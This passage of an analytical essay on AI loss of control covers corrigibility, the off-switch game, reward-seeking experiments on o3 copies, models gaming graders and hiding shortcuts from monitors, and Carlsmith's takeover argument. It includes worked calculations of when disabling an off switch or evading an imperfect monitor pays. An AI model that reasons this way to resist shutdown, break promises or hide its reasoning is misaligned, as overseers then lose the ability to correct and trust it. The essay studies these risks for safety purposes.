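These are serious problems for a definition meant to settle whether something is an agent. They matter less to someone trying to stop a program, who needs to know whether it will find another route when they block the first. That person doesn't need to know whether the program chose its own goal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale with three levels of autonomy: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing objectives of one's own. A machine at the second level could cause a great deal of trouble while pursuing exactly the objective someone gave it.

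### Resistance to correction

A machine can pursue a goal very well without resisting correction. A thermostat doesn't stop anyone from taking it off the wall. A chess program can beat every human player, but it can only make moves on a board, and nothing in its calculations represents the computer's power cable. A torpedo may be impossible to recall after launch, but only because its designers gave it no way to receive the order.

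To resist correction in pursuit of its goal, a machine needs some information about the correction, an available action that would prevent or delay it, and a goal that the correction would hinder. A language-model agent can have all three. It can read a message about a plan to shut it down, and it may have access to the computer it runs on. Yue's email program is a less clear case because it may have lost her instruction.

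In its research on misbehaving AI, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes a model that doesn't recognise the harm it is doing from one that recognises it and goes ahead. The two need different safeguards. To tell them apart, the researchers examine what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, and whether it behaves differently when they alter the run slightly. They also read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, but treat it cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

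Some people have argued that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programmed it with an instinct for self-preservation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, answer with a remark by one of their number, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that is completely indifferent to its own existence would still have a reason to stay on if that was the only way to finish its task. (Whether the same reasoning leads machines to seek power is a further question.)

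In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it, even though its goals would ordinarily give it a reason to resist. They say that, besides obeying an off switch, the AI should not deceive or manipulate the people in charge of it. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any new systems it builds are correctable too.

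Adjusting what a machine values is a surprisingly hard way to get even its off switch to work as intended. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to a machine, being switched off is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, while disabling it is worth 10. The designers could raise the value of being switched off, but if they set it at 12, the machine does best by pressing the switch itself or getting someone else to press it. At exactly 10, the machine has no reason to disable the switch or seek a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and if maintaining it takes any effort, the machine does better to let it break. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise a finding by Soares and colleagues in much the same way, saying that at best the machine can be indifferent between disabling its switch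 and switching itself off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the machine aims at whatever is good for a particular human but is uncertain what that is. When the machine considers an action, it has three options. It can act at once, without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

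Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so switching off, which is worth 0, is better. Waiting for the human to decide is better than either if the human knows which case it is. The human will allow the action when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −20, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the human's decision reflects information the machine lacks.

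This reason disappears when the machine is certain and the human makes mistakes. If the machine is sure that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. A machine trying to help the human therefore does better by disabling the switch. The table adds two cases in between. "Errs" means that the human decides wrongly one time in ten, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one.

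| Machine's belief about the action | The human | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | Never errs | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | Never errs | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% of −20 | Errs | 8.5 | 0 | 8.45 |
| Certain of +10 | Errs | 10 | 0 | 9 |

If the human never errs, the machine always does at least as well by waiting, and strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general and compare it to a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off. If the human errs one time in ten, the better choice depends on *q*, the probability the machine assigns to the action being good. Acting is worth 30*q* − 20 and waiting is worth 11*q* − 2, so the two are equal when *q* is 18/19, or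 about 94.7%. Above that, the machine acts without permission.

The machine has reason to defer only if the human's decisions also depend on whether the action is good. If the human presses the switch at random, the machine learns nothing from a press, and waiting never beats the better of its other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people as neither random nor perfect, making mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The machine can also be right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

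More uncertainty isn't always better, though. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a very uncertain machine will have a strong incentive to ask before acting, but may ask so often that it is no use to anyone. In the table, asking doesn't reduce the human's benefit. If each request reduced it by 3, the machine in the second row would get 6 by asking and 7 by acting.

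The most questionable assumption is that the machine's aim is the human's benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show what would follow if developers could build such a machine, but not how to build one. Training by reward may produce a machine with a different aim. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers agents that receive a reward for completing a mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose the reward is 10, the penalty is 20, and the monitor catches 30% of violations. Breaking the rule to complete the mission then earns 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 on average. If an agent that keeps the rule can expect only 3, training will favour breaking it.

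In the off-switch game, a safety rule would be evidence about what people want, so the machine would have reason to follow it even when nobody was watching. In Baum's analysis, reward can instead favour treating the rule as an obstacle. More training can make this worse by making the agent better at evading the monitor. If the monitor came to catch only 10% of violations, breaking the rule would be worth 8. A better monitor would help, but Baum expects this to become a cat-and-mouse game that developers might have to win every time.

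### Evidence from current models

Researchers have begun to test whether training by reward makes models aim at the reward. This is hard because a model trying to please its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) behaves just like one trying to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

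The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one version's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership or the model's users, preferred the opposite. The other version's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers then gave both versions ordinary coding tasks and measured how far their style followed the grader's preferences.

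If the documents had mentioned only the grader's preference, a model might have adopted it because it assumed users wanted the same thing. When the documents set the grader's preference against the users', the copies often sided with the grader, and more so as training went on. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed comparatively little.

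Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. They gave the models a task that required a restricted tool and made them promise a supervisor not to use it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. A copy from early in training broke it 40% and 24% of the time under the same two conditions, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

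This comes close to running the causal test on a real system. The researchers changed what the model believed its actions would earn, and the late copy acted very differently. The case also resembles the torpedo and the noisemaker, since the machine had learned to follow something other than what its designers wanted. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). In a set of short programming tasks, the measurement identified the right party each time.

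Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and the copies of o3 they used were not the finished version that OpenAI released. The experiment also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. It might treat approval as an end in itself, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model can also follow a grader without resisting correction. If it sought approval, it might readily accept a shutdown that it expected graders to reward. The researchers are more worried about situations in which no grader is present, or in which the grader can no longer affect any outcome the model pursues.

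Other results from 2026 are mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A fall in cheating is good for users, but it is weaker evidence about goals, because a model that tries to please graders will stop cheating if it comes to believe that they penalise it.

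Bengio and colleagues note that scenarios and experiments have also shown that AI agents could pursue goals their operators never specified, such as self-preservation. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied the role of goals in covert misbehaviour by giving models goals that conflicted with their developers'. In *AutoHoney*, they report that having such a goal mattered more than what the goal was, and that even an instruction to promote mechanical pencils led to substantial misbehaviour. Because the researchers supplied the goals, these results don't show how often models acquire conflicting goals on their own.

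Google's report on its own model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), says that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The absence of sabotage is direct evidence against resistance, at least in those tests. How far it extends to ordinary use depends partly on whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test, a problem that Højmark and colleagues raise for safety evaluations in general.

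Dragan and Popa also describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, so anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have seen improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

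## Whether a whole system can have goals

Google's researchers could trace the unmentioned shortcuts to one model and one misplaced penalty, but nobody could trace a city's dependence on cars to a single part. This suggests that a system being out of collective control is a different condition from a machine pursuing its own goals. If so, each should be able to occur without the other.

| | No machine pursues a goal | A machine pursues a goal |
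|---|---|---|
| **People can still change the overall course** | A lorry whose brakes have failed | The late copy of o3 that broke its promise to a supervisor |
| **Nobody can change the overall course** | A car-dependent city | Companies in a race to build agents that act against instructions |

The lorry is out of control in the everyday sense, but it is only rolling downhill, and governments can require better brakes. The researchers who tested the copy of o3 could have deleted it at any time. Bengio described the last combination to the UN Security Council. AI development is an example only if both of his claims are true.

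The table would be misleading if a whole system could pursue goals. System-level autonomy might then be artifact-level goal pursuit on a larger scale, and the city would belong in the right-hand column. There are serious arguments that at least some systems are agents.

### Companies and courts as agents

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that firms, courts, churches and states can be agents in their own right. He follows the usual philosophical view that an agent must have goals and information and be able to act on them. For example, a company that aims at profit stops selling a product when its accounts show that the product loses money.

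Many people take talk of an organisation's goals as shorthand for what its managers or shareholders want, but List replies that social scientists can't do without it. Economists model firms as rational agents, and a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human being does. Political scientists often model the Cold War as a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union. List argues that if the best explanation of a thing's behaviour has to ascribe goals to it, that is a reason to accept that it has them, at least until a better theory comes along, much as physicists accept gravity.

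A voting puzzle that List and his co-author Philip Pettit have used suggests that economists have a reason to use the shorthand besides the time it would take to describe every manager. Suppose a company's policy is to close a factory if it is both unsafe and too expensive to repair, and otherwise to keep it open. Its three directors vote as follows.

| | Is it unsafe? | Would repairs cost too much? | Should it close? |
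|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The company can't follow all three majorities without breaking its own policy. Suppose its rules require the directors to vote on the reasons and base the decision on the results. The company then closes the factory, although two of its three directors think it should stay open. Counting the directors who want closure would therefore give the wrong prediction. Predicting the decision correctly would require knowing what the company officially accepts and how its rules combine votes.

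This doesn't require a group mind in addition to the directors, since every vote comes from a person. In *Group agency and social ontology*, a summary of his work with Pettit, List says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. Others would explain group action entirely in terms of individuals. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with one based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies how people synchronise their intentions.

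Even on List's view, many groups are not agents. He excludes pedestrians who happen to be in the same street, workers on strike, and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because the agents in those cases are still the individuals. By the same standard, a car-dependent city is not an agent. We can explain its dependence on cars by what households, shops and bus companies wanted, without supposing that the city wanted cars.

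### Systems that return to a target

A less demanding definition, from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), includes far more things. Under this definition, an optimising system is one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2). From a guess of 1 it moves to 1.004, slightly closer to the answer of about 1.414. If someone changes the stored guess to 3 while the program is running, its next value is 2.916, and it works its way back down. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (There are limits here too. If someone changes the guess to −1, the program settles on −1.414.)

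If somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders will put it back, so the builders, their materials and the site together form an optimising system. Balls bouncing around a billiard table don't form one, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest.

A ball rolling into a valley also qualifies as an optimising system, and so would the lorry without brakes. Flint therefore compares optimising systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is the range of disturbances that a system can overcome. A barrier stops a rolling ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Duality is the extent to which the part that steers can be separated from the part it steers. The robot is easy to separate from the ball, but a tree can't be divided this way because no single part directs the rest, even when it regrows from a stump. Retargetability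 is how easily a tiny change gives the system a different target. A programmer can redirect the robot by altering a few memory cells, but to make a tree grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to alter the DNA in all its cells.

In a review published with the essay, a reader objects that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without a learning condition, pandemics and runaway global warming also count as optimisers, though they call for quite different remedies. Flint agrees that goal-directed agents are only a small part of the class, so a system can pass this test without being an agent. The test is also provisional, because researchers have not yet settled on a formal definition, according to *Defining optimization* by Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents.

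A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, passes Flint's test. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that checked whether a computer already had a copy. An administrator could fake that answer, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. Copies piled up until computers slowed to a standstill, cleaned machines were reinfected, and Morris could not call the worm back. The worm was robust in that destroying one copy hardly mattered, but it had only a few fixed ways of breaking in. Once administrators had closed those holes, it could not look for others. In Flint's terms it was more like a tree than a robot, since changing one copy left the others unchanged.

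Markets recover from disturbances too. Suppose that at a price of *p*, a town's residents want to buy 120 − 10*p* loaves a day and its bakers want to sell 20*p*. At a price of 4, both numbers are 80. If the bakers charge 5, they bake 100 loaves but sell only 70, so some of them cut their prices. If they charge 3, residents want 90 loaves but find only 60, so the bakers can raise their prices. The price returns to 4, although nobody needs to know that 4 is the target or care whether the price reaches it.

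Now suppose the council taxes the bakers 3 for every loaf. The price settles at 6, where residents buy 60 loaves and bakers, who keep 3 per loaf, want to sell 60. If the market were an agent aiming at a price of 4, we would expect it to try to get around the tax. Individual bakers might do so, by lobbying the council or selling loaves in secret, but they would be pursuing their own goals.

### Efficiency as the target of technique

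Ellul's technique looks like a system that optimises for efficiency. Customs and political schemes may disturb it, but people eventually go back to the most efficient method. *The Technological System* (1980, first published in French in 1977) gives the example of France, which began its nuclear power programme in 1952 with natural uranium reactors because it wanted to be independent of the United States. After some fifteen years of heavy spending, the government admitted its mistake and switched to enriched uranium, which the Americans used. Ellul also compares the technological system to a doll with a lead base, which always regains its balance after a push, "though in a different place from before".

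A system can still have a goal if a disturbance changes where it comes to rest, since a tree that loses a branch also ends up with a different shape. A tree eventually stops growing, whereas Ellul says the technological system can't stabilise. But Flint allows for targets with no upper limit, such as the bank balance of someone trying to make money.

Ellul's claim that the system has no feedback causes more difficulty. He defines feedback as a mechanism that detects a bad result and changes whatever produced it. He says the technological system only compensates for its mistakes, for instance by setting up social services for people who can't cope with its demands. In his examples, builders put up the same cheap housing for twenty years, although it was disastrous for its residents, and people went ahead with the supersonic airliner Concorde and a rubbish incinerator at Pau, in south-west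 France, even after seeing that both projects were disastrous. He thought feedback could come only through human beings, who would have to notice effects that no instrument measures and bring them into technical decisions from the start. Such intervention would contradict the system's autonomy.

The housing is compatible with a goal of efficiency. It was cheap to build, as intended, and failed by a standard that the builders were not applying. A machine with a badly chosen goal fails in the same way. Concorde is different because it also failed commercially, and only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. If the technological system reliably returned to efficiency, it should have dropped Concorde early. The French reactors did return to the efficient course, but only because a government recognised and reversed an error, the kind of human correction that Ellul says the system excludes.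 On these examples, technique is at best a weak optimising system.

Ellul wrote that the system "has no intention and no objective" and "merely rolls along." He thought that engineers mostly begin with the means they already have and see what else these make possible, though people imagine that they begin with a need and look for the means to meet it. His example is makrolon, a plastic that is transparent, unbreakable, heatproof and resistant to warping. Nobody had been looking for such a material, but it became indispensable once chemists had made it.

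This is hard to reconcile with other passages, including one in which he calls technology "an end in itself", or with Heystee's claim that the technological society is organised for maximum efficiency. Much of the conflict disappears if efficiency is the standard engineers use to choose between methods and not a goal of society as a whole. Each engineer can aim at efficiency without anyone aiming at the overall result, as with the bakers and the price of bread.

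Ellul feared that the technological system might still acquire a goal. He thought the system would "close altogether" if nearly everyone accepted an ideal that suited it, such as one architect's proposal to remove people's irrational reactions with chemicals. He called this the true and probably the only danger of technological growth, because people keep some independence as long as technique is merely a collection of means. *Technique and Control* quotes him as saying that nobody can seriously claim that society and the technological system are already the same.

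Heystee concludes that technique is out of control but not "rogue". A rogue AI would frustrate people's purposes from outside. Most people, however, take part in technique willingly and adopt ends that suit it, so there is no machine to switch off or software to reprogram.

### Corporations as runaway AI

Corporations are harder to dismiss as agents than technique is, because they plausibly meet List's conditions. He suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, since both involve goal-directed agents distinct from any individual human.

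In 2017 two science-fiction writers used a similar comparison to criticise business. Ted Chiang, in an essay for BuzzFeed News, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is meant to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. He wrote that technology companies already pursued growth just as single-mindedly, and suspected that when people in Silicon Valley tried to imagine superintelligence, they pictured unrestrained capitalism. He argued that such an AI and a corporation both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal still makes sense. Charles Stross, speaking at a hackers' congress in Leipzig that December, described corporations as very old and very slow AIs.

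The comparison fits corporations better than capitalism, because a corporation has a board, accounts and a procedure for making decisions, and capitalism has none of these. By List's standard, capitalism is more like the town's bread market than like any of the bakeries.

People who regard AI as a new kind of danger reply that corporations are slow, that they consist of people, and that they can't carry out plans that no person understands. A board may spend months on a decision, which gives regulators time to respond. Employees can refuse orders, resign or leak documents. Someone in the company has to think of each step in a plan, so officials of similar ability can usually work out what the company is doing. Standard Oil was immensely rich and dominated American oil refining, but it split into 34 companies after the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911.

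The point about understanding is easy to overstate. Nobody has to understand everything a corporation does, as long as someone understands each part. Companies build airliners, for example, though no single engineer understands everything in one. The replies still give good reasons to think a corporation is easier to correct than a fast machine whose abilities exceed those of any person. They don't show that a corporation has no goals, and Stross had already granted that corporations are slow. The reasons also depend on people doing the work. A company that replaced its staff with AI could keep its legal identity and its pursuit of profit while losing all these restraints.

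### Thousands of copies of one model

Suppose such a company runs ten thousand copies of one AI model. If each copy serves a different customer and they share no information, there is little more reason to call them a group agent than to call the pedestrians one. If they divide up a project, keep shared records and take over one another's tasks when a copy fails, ascribing a goal to the whole group may be the only practical way to predict what they will do together. The agents in the OpenAI incident took a step in this direction when they communicated across test runs. If the copies instead worked for ten thousand competing firms, they might form another market with no goal of its own, even though its members were identical.

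The goals of a model's copies are also unusually easy to change. If the copies all run from one stored set of numbers, the developer can change every copy by changing that set, which nobody could do to a tree or a human workforce. For the same reason, every copy will have any bad goal that the model picked up in training.

The developer loses this advantage once copies are running on computers it doesn't control. People then have to find each copy, as they did with the Morris worm. All the worm's ways of spreading were in its code from the start, but AI agents might look for new ones after people had closed off the old ones.

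### Whether a machine ever acts by itself

Some scholars think it is a mistake to talk about machines as agents at all. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio blame fears of uncontrollable AI partly on "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the people who are essential at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system. They add that the word "autonomy" leads people to credit machines with something like human autonomy. If no AI ever acts apart from people and institutions, then whenever a machine appears to pursue a goal, it may really be a larger system of people, institutions and machines that is pursuing it.

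The anthropologist Lucy Suchman makes a related objection in *The Uncontroversial 'Thingness' of AI* (2023). She argues that even AI's critics treat it as a single thing with powers of its own, and that they help to reinforce this view when they argue about what AI will do. She thinks they should study particular techniques, where people use them, and what the effects are.

Much of this is right. Yue's program could delete her emails because she had given it access to them, and OpenAI's staff had designed the tests that its agents cheated on. Flint's essay also gives the objection some support. Flint considers whether a person's liver is an optimiser that works towards making money, since the person could hardly earn any without it. Flint answers that one often can't single out the part of a system that does the optimising.

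But a thing can depend on its surroundings and still make a difference of its own. A burglar needs roads, tools and buyers for stolen goods, yet the police still have good reason to look for the burglar. To find out what a machine contributes, researchers can hold its surroundings fixed and change only the machine. Højmark and colleagues came close to this when they gave the same task to two versions of the late copy of o3, trained on different documents. One version broke its promise far more often than the other. The researchers caused this difference by choosing the documents, but during the test it was in the models, and looking only at the people and rules around them would have missed it.

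This is also the kind of specific case Suchman asks for, involving one model and one promise. It doesn't support sweeping claims about what "AI" wants.

### What agreement would leave unsolved

Whether something is an agent doesn't settle which kind of control people have lost. A corporation may well be an agent, while the Morris worm, which completely escaped its author's control, barely qualifies as one. A more useful test is to suppose that everyone whose cooperation is needed to change course wanted the change, knew that the others wanted it too, and could rely on them to act. If only the ordinary work of making the change would remain, the loss of control was system-level. If an artifact would still act in ways that kept the old course going, there is an artifact-level problem.

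| | What would remain after everyone agreed to change course |
|---|---|
| **Car-dependent city** | Years of building, which the roads would not undo |
| **Market** | Nothing, since the buyers and sellers are the people who agreed |
| **Corporation** | Winding up its business, since its directors, owners and staff agreed too |
| **Computer worm** | Copies that keep spreading until people close the holes |
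| **AI agents that evade shutdown** | Agents that keep working and may find new routes |

The corporation belongs on the system side even if List is right that it is an agent, because its lawyers, managers and lobbyists carry out its resistance to correction, and that resistance would end if they all stopped. The worm belongs on the artifact side, but only barely, because it persists without adapting. Agreement would end the race to build agents that act against instructions, but it might not stop agents that were already running.

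The test assumes that people would want to change course, which Ellul considered least likely. If he was right about moral autonomy, they would see no reason to, but the obstacle would still be what people value and do.

A company could also move from one side to the other without changing its aims. While people do its work, they can stop it by agreeing to stop. If AI agents take over that work, agreement among the remaining people will stop the company only if the agents accept correction.

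## What the takeover argument assumes

The takeover argument concludes that misaligned AI agents will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. AI agents that refused correction at a single company would be a smaller case of the same failure, but still a serious problem for the people around that company. A leading version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

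Carlsmith begins by contrasting an AI agent that has the wrong objectives with an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or avoid cleanup, whereas the agent might work against the people trying to stop it and might plan better than they do. The argument is therefore about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. It makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It also understands power well enough to work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could plan, but it modeled only the game.

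### Six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the ones before it were true. The last column shows which sense of lost control each premise involves.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| **Possibility:** by 2070, people will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Artifact-level goal pursuit, since these machines plan by definition |
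| **Incentives:** there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Neither alone, but system-level autonomy if people can't jointly refuse |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Artifact-level goal pursuit |
| **Power-seeking:** some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | Artifact-level goal pursuit |
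| **Disempowerment:** this will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | Artifact-level goal pursuit, often helped by system-level autonomy |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Neither, since this is a judgement of value |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative, partly because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. He also noted that the product is a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if some of the premises are false. For example, researchers might build such machines out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

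Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would be just as happy with a fireproof one. Similarly, companies might end up with machines that plan because training such machines is the cheapest way to get some other useful ability. But a strong incentive doesn't by itself take away people's control over what they build. A government may have strong reasons to build a weapon and still decide against it. To get from incentives to deployed machines, Carlsmith's argument also requires that people act on their incentives even though everyone might be better off if nobody did, or that they fail to see the danger.

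Some who are more worried than Carlsmith object to his whole method. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports Nate Soares's concern that it may be wrong to divide the risk into a series of conditions that must all hold. If there are many separate routes to disaster, people need to block them all. The reviewer adds that Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe might happen, but one could instead ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The second question tends to produce higher estimates of risk, because safety then becomes the outcome that depends on many conditions.

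Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares take this view much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI through training, without designing its goals, so a superhuman AI made by anything like current methods would almost certainly want things that nobody intended. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, just as one can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing the moves. They consider it nearly certain that alignment is difficult and that such an AI would seek power. For them, the main open question is whether people will build it, hence the "if" in the title.

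### The first premise since 2021

When Carlsmith wrote, he thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. METR has since tracked part of the change with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had to write longer tasks because the original ones mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

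Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, had already put the pace at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows none yet.

The possibility premise requires more than the ability to complete long software tasks. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research organisation Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and so reward good ones in training. METR finds improvement on tasks that are harder to score too, but a time horizon doesn't measure strategic awareness. The OpenAI incident is better evidence of that, since agents that cheat an evaluator and try to hide it seem to have some grasp of how people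 will respond.

Carlsmith's 65% for the possibility premise now looks far too low. Raising it to 100% and keeping his other numbers increases the total from about 5% to 8%. The incentives premise has also gained support, because companies now sell agents. Carlsmith's main doubt about it was that collections of specialised tools might do the work without any machine that plans. Setting that premise to 100% as well brings the total to just under 10%. The remaining disagreement is therefore nearly all about whether such machines will seek power and whether people can stop them.

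### Why a machine might want power

A machine that has the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Instrumental convergence is the broader claim that the same means are useful for many different final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, and Carlsmith draws on them for a list of such means: survival, protection of current goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. All of these are forms of power, which Carlsmith calls useful almost by definition.

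In a simple example from OpenAI, researchers trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders nevertheless learned to grab blocks and lock them in place as barriers. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over the barriers, the hiders began taking the ramp before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning this involved, and nobody was trying to discourage the behavior.

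A machine can have a bad goal without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could be very harmful, but it would threaten humanity only if the AI also resisted losing control of the grid or broke into other computers to do its job better. In his version of instrumental convergence, machines that plan toward bad objectives and can see that power would be useful will seek it by default. He presents this as an empirical claim that could be false, for instance if training produces machines that never consider such plans.

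Carlsmith argues that many intelligent people show little interest in power because, for most people, seeking it would demand a lot of them and probably fail. Few would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. These people's lack of interest may therefore not count against the idea that intelligent agents tend to seek power.

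### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that this reasoning runs several claims together. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three:

- **Goal realization:** power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

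Thorstad gives money as an example. It would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world, and Thorstad doubts that this is only because they expect to fail.

Thorstad answers the objection that misaligned machines would lack such scruples by arguing that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. The takeover argument requires a machine that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that this weight hardly matters. Developers do sometimes reward the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another,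 which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better.

Thorstad tested this with an example from Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it said it would not, for sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence of what a model would do, as the late copy of o3 showed when it broke its promise to a supervisor. But breaking a promise in a test is very different from pursuing a goal with catastrophic results, so Thorstad is still right to demand a further argument.

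### A theorem about keeping options open

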